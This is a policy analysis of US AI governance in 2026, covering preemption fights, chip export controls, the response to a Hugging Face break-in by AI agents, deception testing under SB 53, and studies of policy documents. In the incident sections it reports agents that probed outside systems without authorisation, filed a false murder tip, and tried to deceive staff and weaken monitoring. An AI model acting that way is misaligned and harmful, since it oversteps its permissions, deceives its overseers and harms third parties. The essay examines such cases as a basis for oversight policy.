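The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force.

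PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association wants a similar compromise, in which Washington oversees national and international risks and states keep control of the uses of AI they already regulate. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, agrees with this division. He also objects to a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

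This division would fit the arguments about targets fairly well, since states have courts and consumer agencies to handle discrimination but no intelligence services. It would work badly if the federal government took over catastrophic risk and then did nothing, so states have a reason to keep their own laws until Congress passes one.

### Chips for China

American export controls on AI chips are binding and have a serious aim, to keep China's military from using the best hardware, but officials have applied them inconsistently.

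In December 2025, the US administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If one accepts the Pentagon's list, the approvals are evidence of poor judgement, but they don't show that the chips reached the Chinese military.

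Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this. A week later it restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Commerce agents had spent months investigating the company before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

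The rental loophole is an example of regulatory mismatch because the rule controlled where chips were, while the danger it was meant to address came from who could use them. Officials have started to correct this, and members of Congress want to go further and ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

### How governments responded to the runaway agents

In 2026, companies disclosed incidents in which AI agents, without authorisation, broke into or probed outside computer systems, including American and Australian government websites.

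Congress was discussing the July break-in at Hugging Face within a day of OpenAI's admission, but it has been slower to legislate. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The White House responded on 29 September, about eleven weeks after the break-in, with its voluntary accord. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control:

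- checks during training and deployment, partly to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to make sure that those checks work
- outside auditors
- a committee of independent board members to review the audits and have problems fixed

The accord's aim is good, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test and many other rules apply only once a company releases a model. But the accord has no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding", while the AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, summed up its message as "Trust us".

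The most useful technical response was the voluntary federal guidance of 16 October on testing AI agents. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it advises developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of agents' reach. Both measures would make a similar break-in harder.

The FTC can compel companies to answer questions, and in October it demanded documents from Anthropic and testimony from its executives. It is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. That law is better suited to a company that exaggerates its safeguards than to one that contains its agents badly, especially when the agents' victims are not its customers. The testimony and documents could still reveal what went wrong.

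Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should come around the end of January 2027. It is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. If courts could make developers pay for harm their agents cause, developers would have a financial reason to contain those agents, at least for harms small enough for a company to afford.

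Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If it succeeded, this would address the cause directly. Virginia's governor ordered a statewide plan for AI-related cyberattacks, with briefings at least every three months and an exercise at least once a year. Virginia will also ask AI companies for the confidential reports they give regulators in New York and the EU. In this way, a small state can benefit from reporting duties it could not easily enforce itself.

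Abroad, the EU already had a reporting duty in place, and Britain budgeted for a unit to deal with rogue agents.

Another possible cause is harder to fix with technical advice. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If the report is right, developers need a reason to accept delays. OpenAI and Anthropic pledged in September to slow down, although no government had ordered them to. Four customers of AI companies then sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's company, claiming that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. OpenAI went further anyway, pausing training of its most capable models and deciding not to release its newest one.

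Employees who notice problems also need protection. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October, and that one of them believed it was because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The accord relies on internal teams but does not protect them from being fired. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it is unclear whether it would cover these three.

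Companies disclosed more incidents after the accord. Anthropic said that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had submitted a false tip about a murder in Philadelphia. OpenAI said that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive its staff and weaken its monitoring. These disclosures don't show that the accord failed, because the incidents may have happened long before the companies disclosed them.

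SB 53 covers only some of this behaviour. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's coding incident might qualify. California's legislators identified the right kind of danger, but their definition probably excludes the most informative example of it so far, the Hugging Face break-in. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in apparently hurt nobody.

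### Has Barnett's forecast come true?

Matthew Barnett expected that before 2035 the United States would require sensible checks for deception in the most powerful models. As of December 2026, it had not done so.

SB 53 comes closest. It requires reports of some deception, and it requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. But developers can choose their own methods, and none of the tests on Barnett's list is compulsory. SB 53 is also a state law, although most leading American developers are headquartered in California.

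The federal measures are less directly relevant. The June order is voluntary and concerns hacking. The accord commits companies to tracking whether their models are aligned, which could include tests for deception, but it does not specify any tests.

Two bills could make the forecast more or less likely to come true. Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act would require audits when AI systems help build new models, which is when a deceptive model could do great damage. Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated to a few congressional offices in October, would require registered evaluators to assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. But the draft would also override some state laws, including SB 53.

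Under Anthropic's draft, the government could ask a court to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That would be hard to prove about a model that hides its intentions. An evaluator might find that a model lies to its developers in 5% of tests but be unable to predict what the model would do or when. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds and change the wording on state laws.

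Barnett's forecast has eight years left to run, and American law is closer to it than in 2023, when there was nothing comparable to SB 53. His more general claim, that governments would pay attention once AI's abilities became visible, has held up well. He also expected this attention to lead to compulsory tests for deception, which has not yet been confirmed.

### Two studies of policy at scale

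Individual measures are easy to select in support of a conclusion. Two groups of researchers instead analysed large collections of policy documents in 2026.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built software to measure which goals an AI policy emphasises (*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*). They interviewed 24 experts and assembled 91 influential policies, mostly American. They then defined 31 things a policy might address, such as testing or whistleblower protection, grouped under five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy.

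The software cut each policy into 200-word passages and turned the passages and definitions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each of the 31 definitions, a policy received the score of its most similar passage. The researchers combined these scores into a score out of 100 for each goal.

Researchers found that AI policies usually pursue several goals at once. The EU's AI Act, for example, scored 61 for safety and security and 53 for national security. They found the same pattern in a separate collection of 883 American documents. This is some evidence that attention to one kind of risk doesn't prevent governments from considering another.

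The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Most scores fell between 40 and 65, and the researchers acknowledge that this kind of software tends to produce middling scores. One relevant passage can also give a long bill a high score. The 20 policies chosen as examples of safety and security scored slightly higher on average for national security, 54.7 against 53.3. The two goals may overlap that much, or the software may distinguish them poorly.

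More importantly, the software does not distinguish between policies that promote something, restrict it or create an exemption from it, so a law that required safety tests and a law that exempted companies from them could get similar scores. Colorado's 2024 law covered its own goal more broadly than any other policy in the collection did, scoring above 67 on three of the five topics under civil and human rights, but it never took effect. One expert interviewed wanted every goal's score to include a measure of enforcement.

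Migineishvili and colleagues searched for AI committees in all 50 states and found 31, of which 18 had published reports. They read the reports themselves and scored each one from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed AI's benefits in each of nine areas of life, and did the same for AI's risks. In government services, the reports' scores totaled 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks. No report mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture.

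The comparison of the reports with the research literature used a lenient test to pick out individual risks. With 24 kinds of risk, four or five might have passed by chance, and five did. But chance is very unlikely to explain the most striking result, that AI pursuing its own goals appears in nearly half of the papers and none of the reports.

The reports' recommendations were often vague. Many recommended better public understanding of AI, risk assessments and human oversight, without defining terms such as "high-risk". One advised the state to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" without giving further detail. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups.

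These reports are a poor guide to later laws, though. California's 2023 report was one of the 18 that did not mention AI pursuing its own goals. Two years later the state passed SB 53, which addresses that kind of danger. In between, the governor asked a separate panel of experts for advice, and SB 813 adopts one of its main recommendations. So a state that starts with the wrong list of risks can correct it fairly quickly if it asks different people.

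### Bad aim, weak enforcement or too early to tell

Few of the measures in the table had an obviously wrong target. The campaign against state AI laws is the best candidate, because it treats the cost of complying with them as a more urgent problem than the harms they address. Someone who thinks America's greatest risk is falling behind China in AI would disagree that this target is wrong. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 are a clearer case of a wrong instrument, if Anthropic is right that less capable models could do the same things.

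Weak enforcement is more common. New York City's hiring law and the chip export controls are both weakly enforced, and the accord and the October guidance have no enforcement at all. These last two address the right danger, but the careful companies that may follow them closely are the ones that needed them least.

A rule can also fail because a government drops it. The 2023 executive order, SB 1047 and Colorado's original law were all dropped or blocked before anyone could see how well they worked, so they aren't evidence that such rules succeed or misfire. They show that ambitious measures are hard to keep, which is a reason to judge a proposal partly by whether it will survive the next governor or president.

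The EU's duties for general-purpose models, SB 53, SB 813 and the RAISE Act are too new to judge. Some evidence should arrive soon, because from January 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents developers report. If the summary for 2026 contains few incidents, people can compare it with what the companies have already admitted publicly.
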